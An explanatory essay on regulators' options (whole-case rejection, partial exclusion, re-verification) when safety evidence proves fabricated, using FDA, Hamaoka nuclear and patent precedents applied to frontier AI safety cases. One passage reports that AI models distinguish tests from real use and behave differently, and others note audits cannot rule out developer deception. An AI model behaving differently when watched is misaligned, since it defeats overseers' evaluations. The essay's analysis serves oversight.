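# How regulators should respond when a developer's safety evidence is found to be fabricated

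## What fabricated safety evidence is and what the regulator must decide

Fabricated safety evidence is a record of a test that did not happen, or did not happen as described, which a company submits to a regulator as genuine. The company (called the developer here, and the applicant or sponsor in drug and device rules) wants permission to build, sell or keep running something dangerous, such as a medicine, a heart valve, a reactor or, more recently, a powerful AI model. When the regulator finds that one record is false, it has to decide what to do about the rest of the file, much of which may be sound.

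Regulators of medicines, medical devices and nuclear plants have all faced this decision. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), a policy guide for its staff, it had already found that eleven generic drug companies had falsified data in their applications and that four of its own employees had taken illegal gratuities from generic drug companies. As of November 2026, no AI regulator appears to have ruled publicly on fabricated safety evidence, so the precedents come from these older industries and apply to AI only by analogy.

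### Safety cases and the developer's records

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Its use has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

The top layer of a safety case is the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It divides this into two smaller claims: that the system would give attackers no extra help with conventional cyberattacks, even with its safeguards removed, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. The argument explains why the smaller claims, if true, establish the larger one. The bottom layer is the evidence, which consists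 of test results, logs and studies. If a record in that layer is fabricated, a reviewer can find every step of the argument valid and still approve something that nobody tested.

Regulators rarely run the tests themselves. FDA's 1991 guide described application data as the main basis for deciding whether an applicant can make a safe product. Inspectors can visit a factory or audit a sample of records, but they cannot redo years of trials for every applicant.

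Regulators depend on developers even more in AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which systems a company runs internally or what those systems can do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that public information seldom reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance for outside audits and judge the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest would let auditors rule out deception serious enough to matter. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, so even a competent audit today relies heavily on the developer's word.

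### How AI developers present safety evidence now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most leading developers have a frontier safety policy, a protocol for keeping the risks of such models acceptable. The evaluation organisation METR counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Test results usually appear in a model's technical report or "system card". Developers have also begun to write for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a document explaining how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, for some risks, models it uses only internally.

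Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks. A business that builds on a frontier model could use the developer's safety case as part of its own, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers do not currently make such cases available.

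Outsiders typically get a score, a summary or a few chosen examples. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that this is too little for anyone to rerun the test. A developer may report, for instance, that outside testers found that its model gave no dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, yet it will almost never publish the test protocol or the reason for choosing the danger threshold. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which they chose because they regard its disclosure as the most cooperative now available. Anthropic released the model in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside British bodies also evaluated it. Anthropic still redacted key sections, and its capability tests relied substantially on internal methods.

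None of this suggests that anyone fabricated evidence, but it does mean that an outsider who suspected fabrication would struggle to confirm it, and governments sometimes would too. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, 2026), though it still relies on definitions that the developers partly set. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only when their developers cooperate. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

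### Five things that can be wrong with a test record

A record might state that testers tried 400 times to get a model to help them break into a company's network, and that the model refused every time. Such a record could have at least five different defects.

A test record is invented if nobody made the attempts. It is altered if testers made them and the model helped in thirty cases, but someone changed the thirty to a zero. Selective reporting under a false description of the method is harder to catch, because every number can be real. Testers might run six sets of 400 attempts, keep the only set without a failure, and write that they had chosen it in advance. The earthquake data that Chubu Electric submitted for its Hamaoka nuclear plant in Japan are an example of such selective reporting. Invention, alteration and falsely described selection all count as fabrication, because in each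 case the test did not happen as described and somebody knew it.

A developer that selects flattering results has not fabricated evidence unless it also describes its method falsely. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla showed Swedish and Dutch regulators its own driving-safety figures, which researchers call misleading. That dispute is about what the figures show. Omitting evidence is not fabrication either, because a regulator can see that a document is missing but may not know that one contains false information. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised. If the allegation is right, OpenAI broke a commitment and perhaps a law, but did not fabricate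 evidence by doing so.

An honest error can make a record just as false as an invented one. The testers might have made all 400 attempts on the wrong model, for example, because a colleague had mislabelled a file. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real incident in which Anthropic told its models during tests that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online and nobody noticed for about three months. A tester who copied "no internet access" into a record would have made a false statement in good faith.

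With the last defect, nobody has lied and the record is accurate, but the test measured the wrong thing. The testers made 400 crude attempts that no competent attacker would bother with, and the model refused every one. A better test would fix this. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect evidence that the defect is common in AI. They report that comparisons of attack success rates across systems often rest on poor measurements, and they cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

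A regulator may at first be unable to tell an invented run from a real run whose logs somebody lost, because both appear as a record with no supporting logs. Only an investigation will distinguish them.

### Intent and materiality

Two further legal questions are whether the person who made a false statement knew it was false (intent) and whether the falsehood could affect the regulator's decision (materiality). Intent separates fraud from mistake, so it matters greatly in deciding whether anyone should be punished. The materiality test prevents a sound application from being rejected over a wrong date on a cover sheet.

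When the FDA was drafting its policy on fabricated data, some drug companies and trade associations wanted it to establish intent before it started questioning an applicant's data. The agency declined in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), replying that sloppiness also makes data unreliable and that a pattern of errors on material subjects can cast doubt on an applicant's data generally. Intent could still matter at a later stage. If a developer had made a false statement inadvertently and could readily correct it, the FDA might not insist on a new application.

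One commenter suggested that where nobody could prove intent, the FDA should ask whether the false data had been material to the approval, and should simply remove "nonpivotal" studies (those that were not the main basis for the approval) from the file. The agency also rejected this suggestion, saying that an applicant who had submitted fraudulent data would ordinarily have to withdraw the application and submit a new one, even if the data came from a nonpivotal study.

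The commenter and the FDA seem to have used different tests of materiality. The commenter asked whether the approval would have stood without the false study. The FDA's answer makes more sense if the test is what the false study reveals about everything submitted with it. A record can be immaterial on the commenter's test and still be very material on the FDA's.

Even on the narrower test, the importance of one record depends on how the argument uses it. A 2025 study of the cyber-risk claim by Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. Because the probabilities multiply, 95 percent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 percent confidence in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95). If one component rested on an invented record and confidence in it fell to 50 percent, confidence in the whole would drop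 to about 48 percent. Losing one of several independent lines of evidence for the same claim would do far less damage.

### The eleven-record case

In an imagined case, an AI developer asks a regulator for permission to release a new model. Its safety case contains eleven in-house test records all marked as passes, a study of the model's safeguards by an outside laboratory, and a plan for monitoring the model after release. The regulator has checked only one of the in-house records, picked at random, and found that the test was never run.

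The regulator now knows that one of the passes is worthless as evidence. It does not know whether the model would have failed that test, because the real result is missing. It also does not know who wrote the record, whether any manager was aware of it, or whether the other ten records describe real runs. The laboratory's study deserves some trust because different people produced it. The monitoring plan contains no results to fabricate, but its value depends on the developer's willingness to carry it out.

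### Three responses

The regulator can choose whole-case rejection, which means refusing the entire submission, or withdrawing approval if the product already has it. In 1991, the FDA ordinarily intended to do this when fraudulent data made an application unreliable, even if the applicant offered replacement data as an amendment. The applicant could submit a new application, but it had to identify the false parts of the old one, and the chief executive or an equivalent officer had to personally certify that the new one was true. Rejection is therefore milder than debarment, which bans a company from filing new applications for a set period.

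Partial exclusion means removing the fabricated record and judging the case on the remaining evidence. In the eleven-record case, the regulator would decide on ten test records, the laboratory's study and the monitoring plan. It might give the ten records full weight, or less weight because they were submitted with a fabricated one. The commenter who wanted nonpivotal studies taken out of drug applications was asking for a version of this. Partial exclusion is appealing because a genuine test is still genuine when other records in the file are fabricated.

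Under re-verification, the regulator suspends its decision while someone checks the remaining evidence or repeats the tests. The FDA does this through a validity assessment, in which it checks whether it can rely on an applicant's data before reviewing the science. The AI regulator would look for the computer logs of the ten remaining runs or have the tests repeated. Waiting is not automatically the cautious choice, because a model already on sale would stay on sale unless the regulator also ordered a halt.

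A regulator can combine these responses. The FDA's policy called for suspension first, then refusal if the data proved unreliable. The main disagreement is over what a regulator should do by default when it has found one false record and knows nothing more.

### What the evidence shows and what the developer deserves

Arguments over that default often conflate what the evidence now shows about the product with what the developer deserves for deceiving the regulator.

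FDA tried to keep its fraud policy separate from punishment. When a commenter called for heavier sanctions on deliberate deceivers, the agency replied that the policy imposed no new sanctions. When another complained that companies had no incentive to admit fraud, it said that its policy on civil and criminal penalties covered that issue, while the fraud policy dealt with the reliability of data and the use of reviewers' time. The agency also declined to make a general exception for companies that cooperated, so it would ordinarily withdraw an approval based on fraudulent data even if the company had since been helpful.

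The eleven-record case shows why the regulator should decide on release separately from punishment. Suppose the regulator has all eleven tests run independently and the model passes every one. The tests now support release, but the developer still lied and may deserve a fine. Or suppose the employee who invented the record confesses and resigns, and the company pays its fine in full. The punishment may be sufficient, but the regulator still doesn't know whether the other ten tests were run.

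The questions overlap on how many people knew of the fabrication and how senior they were. These facts affect both how much blame the developer bears and how likely it is that other records are false. A regulator can use them to answer both questions, as long as it keeps track of which one it is answering. Otherwise, it may reject a safe product out of indignation, or accept an apology and approve a model on ten records that nobody has checked.

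## The case for rejecting the whole submission

Nobody may sell a drug or start a reactor that needs a regulator's permission until the regulator is satisfied that it is safe enough. The regulator doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. The argument for rejecting the whole submission rests on this burden of proof. A developer whose submission contains a fabricated record may still have built a safe product, but it hasn't shown that the product is safe, which is enough for the regulator to refuse permission.

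The developer carries the burden of proof because it ran the tests, holds the logs and will profit from approval. That burden includes showing that its test records describe real tests, but regulators usually assume they do, since they could hardly work if they had to authenticate every page. When regulators find an invented record, they have good reason to stop assuming this, and the developer must then prove that its other records are genuine. In the eleven-record case, the developer would have to do so for the ten unchecked records even if the regulator could not show that any of them was false. It would need evidence from outside the file, because the regulator now doubts the file itself.

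It is also hard to separate true records from false ones in a file written to deceive. A person who invents a result will make it agree with the genuine results around it. Colleagues may then rely on the invented result and, for instance, skip a follow-up test that a failure would have required. A reviewer who removes the invented record will not notice that the test is missing. Reviewers who try to repair such a file end up building the developer's case for it, which delays the review of honest applicants.

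A regulator can accept the argument from the burden of proof without believing that everything in the file is false. Supporters of rejection often add that one fabrication makes others more likely and that a harsh rule deters fraud, but the argument needs neither claim. It holds that the developer should do the work of rebuilding a file that nobody can now trust.

### The FDA's refusal rule

The best-known rule of this kind, FDA's policy guide CPG 120.100, came out of a bribery inquiry. In July 1988 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives began investigating generic drug manufacturers and FDA staff. FDA's own inquiries into gratuities and questionable data then uncovered what it called "broad patterns and practices of fraud" in generic drug applications. The guide followed in July 1991. It also covers medical devices, biological products and food additives, and it treats the acts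 of an applicant's employees and agents as the applicant's own.

The refusal rule applies when the FDA finds fraudulent data in an application and concludes from this that the data in the application are unreliable. The agency then ordinarily intends to refuse the application if it is pending, or to begin withdrawing approval if the product already has it.

The guide gives no separate reason for each of these requirements, but each has a practical effect. A new application makes the company vouch again for every study in it, including those that nobody had questioned. A list of the false parts helps reviewers find the conclusions that depended on them. The certificate makes it harder for a chief executive to say later that the company's leaders didn't know about the fabrication.

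Under the guide, the FDA will also not approve an application if unresolved questions about reliability keep it from meeting the criteria for approval. The FDA therefore doesn't have to prove that each doubtful record is false before it rejects the application, and an applicant gains nothing by leaving the agency uncertain.

The word "ordinarily" in the policy lets FDA staff make exceptions, and the agency generally carries out a validity assessment before it decides. A refused company can apply again, but it will ordinarily have to take corrective steps first.

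### Mid-Link and SDWH

In 2025 the FDA applied the same reasoning to two contract laboratories, which medical device manufacturers hire to test, for example, whether a material damages cells or causes allergic reactions. The manufacturers then include the results in their submissions.

On 30 December 2024, the FDA wrote to Mid-Link Technology Testing, a laboratory in Tianjin, China. FDA analysts had found identical or nearly identical results on different dates in cytotoxicity studies, which test whether a material is poisonous to cells. In studies of allergic sensitisation, different groups of guinea pigs on different dates had the same set of body weights before treatment. A pig study of a device that reinforces surgical staple lines contained implausible assessments of bleeding and implausible weight gains after the procedure. The FDA considered the matching results highly improbable and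 judged the pig data inconsistent with how healthy animals normally respond and vary.

The agency asked Mid-Link to explain the anomalies, why it had not noticed them, and how its procedures had allowed them. It also asked whether other studies had similar problems. Finally, it asked for any reason this evidence should not cast doubt on all the data the laboratory had ever produced or would produce for FDA submissions.

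Mid-Link replied on 29 January 2025 that it had opened an investigation and that an independent third party would verify the results, and it asked for a meeting. FDA (2025) answered on 26 February that Mid-Link had not fully addressed any of the five requests. The agency declined the meeting and rejected all data from all studies conducted at the firm, writing that it had "no reason to believe that any data that you have produced are reliable".

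The FDA rejected all of Mid-Link's studies without claiming to have examined each one and found it false. It had found several that it regarded as copied, falsified or otherwise invalid, had asked for a reason to trust the others, and had received none. The rejection came only eight weeks after the first letter. If the agency had needed to examine every study before rejecting it, manufacturers could have kept relying on the unexamined ones for much longer.

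The second laboratory was the Sanitation & Environment Technology Institute of Soochow University in Suzhou, known as SDWH. According to FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, it too had "in several instances" copied results from another study or created falsified or otherwise invalid data, and the agency rejected all of its studies as well. The phrase "or otherwise invalid" can cover data that are unusable but not invented. Mid-Link's duplicated body weights look much more like fabrication than poor technique, but FDA did not publicly classify every faulty result as one or the other. In September 2024, FDA had already sent both laboratories warning letters about failures of laboratory oversight and violations in animal care.

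Each of the two bans lasts until the laboratory has adequately addressed the problems. For Mid-Link, the FDA said this might include providing documents to show that the firm had adopted and was following procedures to prevent copied or falsified data. The agency added that it might inspect the laboratory to check.

These decisions differ from whole-case rejection because the FDA rejected everything from one source, whereas the 1991 rule rejects everything in an application. If a manufacturer used Mid-Link for one test and its own engineers for ten others, the ban would not affect the other ten. Nothing in the letter stops that manufacturer from having another laboratory repeat the Mid-Link test. The manufacturer therefore loses only part of its evidence, although the device may be unable to reach the market without that part.

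### Hamaoka

The Hamaoka nuclear plant in central Japan shows what can happen when the rest of a safety case depends on the false evidence. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, shut down the working reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster. The government had requested the shutdown because seismologists expect a very large earthquake in the area. The company applied to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to review unit 4 in February 2014 and unit 3 in June 2015, hoping to restart both.

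The review depended on the standard ground motion, which is the strongest shaking that the plant must be able to withstand. Chubu estimated it with computer simulations of earthquakes. The company told the NRA at a meeting in 2019 that it would run 20 simulations under different conditions and select the wave closest to their average as the representative one.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company had instead produced many sets of 20 simulations before 2018 and submitted only one set. At some point after that, it began choosing the wave it wanted first and then picking 19 others that would make it look average. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a thousand simulations give strengths between 60 and 140, with an average of 100. An engineer who wants a low figure can choose a wave with a strength of 80, add 19 others that also average 80, and present the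 first as typical. All 20 simulations are real, but the description of how the engineer selected them is false.

In 2023 the NRA called Chubu's standard ground motion "generally appropriate". It learned of the manipulation only in February 2025, through an outside tip, and its staff began questioning the company that May. Chubu told the NRA in December that it had confirmed fraudulent activity, and made the matter public on 5 January 2026.

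The NRA halted the review two days later. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the case a fabrication of safety data and said the review would have to be redone. Koshun Yamaoka, the commissioner in charge of earthquake questions, said the misconduct "fundamentally overturns the premise of the review". On 14 January the NRA said it would order a detailed report from Chubu and pause its review, according to Arab News' *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* (2026). It also sent inspectors to Chubu without waiting for the company's internal investigation.

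The inspectors found that Chubu had continued the deception during the NRA's investigation, rewriting data connected with the selection after questioning began in May 2025. The rewriting affected 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company had asked a contractor to choose favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that the inspectors also found that almost nobody had kept records when the company set the maximum ground motion.

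A company-appointed committee of outside lawyers published its report on 14 September. It concluded that at least 208 of the 225 suspect ground-motion assessments involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee could not judge the other 17 because too little documentation survived. It found that the falsification began in 2012 or earlier, before the company applied to restart the plant. Senior managers had pressed staff over delays to the restart and dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

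Chubu announced on the same day that it would withdraw both applications because of serious doubts about the reliability of the documents and about its own conduct during the review. It filed the papers on 25 September. The NRA said that no applicant had withdrawn from such a screening because of misconduct before, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*.

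The industry ministry separately ordered Chubu on 6 November to improve its operations, the fourth such order to a major electricity company under Japan's electricity business law, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Gets Biz Improvement Order over Data Scandal*. Chubu submitted its plan on 26 November and announced penalties for 13 people. The plan included stronger compliance and better channels for whistleblowers, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. Chubu concluded that its recent scandals all happened because staff who discovered errors put consistency with existing plans ahead of correcting them, according to Jiji Press' *中部電、勝野氏ら元役員７人処分*.

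### Whether the regulator rejected the Hamaoka applications

The NRA appears never to have formally rejected Chubu's reactors. Some press accounts state that it cancelled the screening in January, and its chairman, Yamanaka, did say then that he expected the screening "to go back to square one", quoted in Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped* (2026). But a week later the NRA announced only a pause. In July Yamanaka was still just signalling that it might disapprove the reactors, with a final decision to follow the committee's report. Chubu withdrew eleven days after that report came out, and no published account mentions a decision in between.

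The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA)'s procedure for withdrawn applications, *取下書の提出があった申請の取扱要領* (2021), supports this reading. The NRA makes no decision on an application if it receives the applicant's withdrawal before announcing one. Once the NRA has notified the applicant of a decision, the applicant can no longer withdraw. Since the NRA has treated the Hamaoka applications as withdrawn, it presumably had not notified Chubu of a refusal.

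The company may still be penalised. A Xinhua report dated 1 December, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026), cites Japanese media and their unnamed sources as saying that the NRA's secretariat had placed the violation in the most serious of four categories. It adds that the authorities expected to sanction the company before the end of the year. Any such sanction would be for breaking safety-management rules and would not be a ruling on the applications the company has already withdrawn.

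For Chubu, the practical result is much the same as a refusal, with more than ten years of review wasted. According to Jiji Press' *中部電、さらなる困難直面*, an official of the NRA's secretariat said that the contents of the applications were unreliable, that nobody could tell how long it would take to make them reliable, and that any new application would start from the beginning.

A regulator that refuses an application can state which evidence it disbelieved and why, and later applicants can learn from its reasons. The public lost that benefit when Chubu withdrew its application before the NRA had to give any. The withdrawal procedure requires a company to state its reason for withdrawing, but unlike the FDA's policy, it does not require a later application to identify the false parts of the old one or include the chief executive's certificate. The NRA may well demand similar assurances if Chubu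 reapplies, which the company still intends to do.

The NRA responded differently in an earlier case. The operator of the Tsuruga 2 reactor had changed descriptions in its records of rock samples from "unconsolidated" to "consolidated" without explanation. These descriptions were relevant to whether a fault beneath the site had moved in relatively recent times. The company said the new wording reflected later, more detailed observations. The NRA stopped its review meetings in August 2021 but resumed the review in October 2022. Its inspectors had been unable to confirm any intent to falsify and were satisfied that the company had improved how it prepared documents, according to Jiji Press' *敦賀原発の審査再開へ 地質データ書き換えで中断* (2022). The NRA later rejected the reactor for not meeting the rule on active faults. It was the first reactor the NRA had found unable to pass under the 2013 safety standards,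 according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the NRA seems to have been willing to continue with an altered file unless it could establish deceit, in which case it called for a fresh start.

Hamaoka strongly supports rejection because the false figure was the standard ground motion, which engineers use to decide how strong the buildings and equipment must be. If that figure is too low, someone can calculate a wall's strength correctly and still approve a wall that is too weak. Partial exclusion would have left the NRA without the figure it needed to judge much of the remaining evidence.

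The NRA was also poorly placed to supply the missing figure. In November Kotaro Tatsumi, a Japanese Communist Party member of parliament, asked it to run its own seismic analysis as a cross-check, and it declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), an article in his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. A regulator that does not rerun the applicant's calculations can get a reliable figure only from the applicant.

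In the eleven-record case, the ten unchecked test records probably came from the same team as the invented one, so the regulator has reason to doubt them all. But the outside laboratory's study of the safeguards does not depend on that team's work the way a wall at Hamaoka depends on the ground motion. Rejecting the study as well therefore needs a further justification, such as the regulator's right to a complete and honest application.

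### Unenforceable patents

American patent law has a rule much like whole-case rejection, called inequitable conduct, though judges have narrowed it. Patent examiners, like safety regulators, rely heavily on what applicants disclose. If a court finds that an applicant deceived the US Patent and Trademark Office, it can hold the whole patent unenforceable, including claims (the numbered statements of what the patent covers) that the deception did not affect.

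The doctrine grew out of cases of outright fabrication. In *Hazel-Atlas Glass v. Hartford-Empire* (1944), Hartford-Empire's representatives had written an article praising the company's glassmaking technology and arranged for a union president to sign it as his own. The company used the article to help persuade the Patent Office to grant a patent. The Supreme Court refused to let the company argue that the article had made no difference, and ordered the lower courts to undo a judgment that had enforced the patent.

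Over the following decades, courts extended the doctrine to much less serious faults, often an applicant's failure to mention an earlier publication. Some judges accepted weak evidence of intent to deceive when there was strong evidence that the information was important. Defendants in patent suits had a strong incentive to make the accusation, since one success would defeat the entire patent.

In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the US federal appeals court that specialises in patents decided that courts were too quick to hold patents unenforceable because an applicant had misled the patent office. The case concerned a patent on test strips for measuring blood sugar. The applicant had told the US patent office that an earlier patent required a protective membrane when the strip was used on whole blood, but had not disclosed statements to the European Patent Office that arguably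 contradicted this. A trial judge had held the patent unenforceable. The appeals court set aside that ruling and sent the case back for the judge to apply a stricter test.

Under the new test, the accuser must prove that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the office and, ordinarily, that the office would have refused at least one claim if it had known the truth. Strong evidence on one point can no longer make up for weak evidence on the other.

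The majority was worried about what the old rule had done to honest applicants and to the courts. It called the remedy the "atomic bomb" of patent law, because the loss of one patent could spread to related patents and the owner could not fix the problem through re-examination. It cited an estimate that defendants alleged inequitable conduct in 80 percent of infringement cases. The rule was meant to help examiners, but it overloaded them, because applicants sent masses of marginal documents to avoid being accused of hiding one.

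Even so, the court left an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. In those cases, the accuser does not have to show that the truth would have changed the office's decision. The court applied the exception in *Intellect Wireless v. HTC* (2013), where an inventor had falsely sworn that he had built and demonstrated his invention. His lawyers filed a corrected declaration, but the court held that this was not enough because they had never told the office plainly what had been false. The FDA's requirement that a new application identify the false parts of the old one serves a similar purpose.

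*Therasense* therefore supports a narrower version of whole-case rejection. For omissions and doubtful statements, the court asked whether the truth would have changed the decision, which is roughly the materiality test a commenter had urged on the FDA twenty years earlier. For fabricated evidence, it kept a rule closer to the FDA's. The main remaining difference is that a court must find intent to deceive before it can strike down a patent, while the FDA declined to require intent before questioning an applicant's data.

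A safety regulator has some reason to be stricter than a patent court. A refused developer can apply again, whereas an unenforceable patent is usually lost for good. A wrongly approved reactor also endangers people who had no part in the application. But the warning about excessive disclosure applies to AI regulation too. If an AI regulator rejected whole files over any omission or mistake, developers would have good reason to send it every log they had, and invented records would be harder to find among them. This is a reason to reject whole files only for fabrication.

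### The loss of sound evidence

Rejecting the whole submission discards good evidence along with bad. The FDA acknowledges in its notifications on the two Chinese laboratories that decisions against devices with unreliable test data may delay or reduce access to devices it ultimately authorises, and may disrupt supplies. Some of the manufacturers who lose time will not have known what their laboratory was doing.

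Supporters of rejection can reply that a developer may resubmit its genuine records in a new application, with the logs, samples or witnesses that show they are genuine. The developer knows far better than the regulator where to find such proof. On this view, rejection delays the use of genuine test results only by the time needed to authenticate them, and the developer pays for most of that work.

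The objection is much weaker when the developer cannot supply the proof. Some of the 17 Hamaoka assessments that the committee could not classify may have been sound. But a regulator that cannot tell sound assessments from manipulated ones cannot safely rely on any of them, so it loses little usable evidence by rejecting them all.

The reply is weaker when delay does harm. At Hamaoka, much of that harm will fall on Chubu. Japanese law allows operators to extend a reactor's 60-year limit by the time it spent under review, but not by time it stood idle through the operator's fault, and unit 3 is already 39 years old. When the FDA withdraws a medicine or delays a device, the harm may instead fall on patients, who did not write the false record and may have no alternative treatment. The argument from the burden of proof rests on the assumption that refusal is the safe outcome, which is reasonable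 for an idle reactor or an unreleased AI model but much less so for a medicine that people already depend on.

Another laboratory can rerun a study of cells in a dish fairly easily, but a new clinical trial may expose a second group of patients to risk to learn something the first trial had already established. If independent investigators ran the first trial and still hold its original records, a regulator that insisted on a new one would be putting its procedure ahead of patients' safety. The FDA's policy doesn't require a new trial in that case. A company may submit the genuine trial again in its new application, and because the policy is qualified by the word "ordinarily", the agency may keep an approval in place where withdrawal would do more harm than the false record did.

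## The case for striking out the false part and weighing the rest

Regulators who keep a sound trial when the company lied elsewhere in the same file believe that a decision about a product should follow the evidence about that product. If doctors gave a medicine to 9,000 people and counted their strokes correctly, the count is still correct when somebody at another hospital forged a record.

Supporters of partial exclusion can accept that the developer must meet its burden of proof with the evidence that remains once the regulator has removed the forged record. But suppose two companies submit equally good trials of two medicines, and the second also submits a forged study that its application didn't need. If the regulator approves the first medicine and refuses the second, much of the harm falls on patients who need the second medicine and had nothing to do with the forgery. The authorities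 could instead fine the second company or prosecute its managers.

The obvious reply is that the forgery also casts doubt on the second company's trials, so the two files are not equally good. Supporters therefore need a way to account for this doubt when regulators remove false evidence.

### The removal-and-reanalysis method

The method has six steps.

1. Identify the affected records. These include the records that the regulator knows are false and any others that the same people had the opportunity to falsify.
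2. Trace every claim in the application that depends on those records, including claims that depend on them indirectly.
3. Remove the records.
4. Re-run the analysis on the remaining evidence.
5. Repeat the analysis on the worst plausible assumption about the doubtful records.
6. Check whether the conclusion still holds each time.

Statisticians call such repeated calculations sensitivity analyses. Removing a record treats the test as if nobody had planned it, but the fabricator may have been hiding a failure. In the fifth step, the regulator therefore asks what would follow if the true result had been bad.

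### ARISTOTLE

The FDA followed much of this method when it reviewed ARISTOTLE, a trial of the anti-clotting drug apixaban, which Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer sell as Eliquis. The trial compared apixaban with an older drug, warfarin, in more than 18,000 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The FDA found evidence of fraud at a site in China. In Vivo Blog (2013) reported that employees of Bristol-Myers Squibb and its contractor PPD had altered source records before an FDA inspection to hide violations of the rules for conducting trials. The agency extended its review by three months.

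The site, in Shanghai, had treated only 35 patients, but the employees responsible had also worked at 24 of the trial's 36 Chinese sites, according to The Hospitalist. The FDA therefore ran the analysis without the Shanghai site, then without the 24 sites, and finally without any Chinese site. López-López and colleagues quote the agency's results in The BMJ's *Authors' response to Owens and Abrams response to Lopez-Lopez et al. 2017*.

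| Sites included | Patients | Stroke or systemic embolism | Death from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 18,200 | 0.79 (0.66–0.95) | 0.89 (0.80–1.00) |
| Without Shanghai | 18,166 | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) | 0.90 (0.80–1.00) |
| Without the 24 sites | 17,567 | 0.78 (0.65–0.96) | 0.89 (0.79–0.99) |
| Without any Chinese site | 17,358 | 0.76 (0.63–0.92) | 0.88 (0.79–0.98) |

The figures are hazard ratios, which compare how often an event happened in the two groups. A ratio of 0.79 means that the rate of stroke or systemic embolism (a clot that blocks an artery elsewhere in the body) was 21 percent lower with apixaban than with warfarin. The 95 percent confidence interval, in brackets, is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes 1, the trial has not shown a difference by the usual standard.

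Apixaban's advantage over warfarin in preventing strokes hardly changed, and it was slightly larger without the Chinese sites. According to NEJM (2013), the FDA's reviewers concluded that the problem had not substantially altered the trial's results.

The FDA's published review did not include its figures for heart attacks and bleeding, although the agency wrote that excluding sites had made no material difference to its analyses of major and severe bleeding. López-López and colleagues therefore tested these outcomes on the harsh assumption that the suspect sites had reported no events among their apixaban patients, when those patients had really suffered them as often as apixaban patients elsewhere. Correcting for this multiplies the event rate for apixaban by (*s* + *r*)/*r*, where *s* is the number of apixaban patients at the suspect sites and *r* is the number at the remaining sites.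 The multiplier is about 1.002 for Shanghai alone and about 1.05 for all the Chinese sites.

Even the larger correction raised the odds ratio for major bleeding only from 0.694 to 0.729. Readers can interpret this ratio much like a hazard ratio here. The upper end of the corrected ratio's confidence interval was 0.841, so the result still favored apixaban. López-López and colleagues call this an extreme scenario, but a regulator could choose a harsher one. If a fabricator had moved events from apixaban patients to warfarin patients, the warfarin count would also be too high, and their formula doesn't correct for that.

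The method worked well on ARISTOTLE for two reasons. The FDA knew where the suspect employees had worked, so it could remove every site they might have affected without first proving which records were false. The 36 Chinese sites also had fewer than 5 percent of the patients in total, so removing all of them would still leave plenty of evidence.

The evidence that the drug reduced deaths was weak even before the FDA removed anything. The confidence interval for death from any cause reached 1.00, and FDA staff called the benefit "marginal" and "fragile", according to Pink Sheet's *“Marginal” Mortality Benefit Belongs In Eliquis’ Label, But Not The Indication Statement*. The agency put the finding in the label's clinical studies section but left it out of the indication, which states what the drug is for. A regulator using partial exclusion can likewise approve only the claims that the remaining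 evidence supports.

### Meta-analyses without ARISTOTLE

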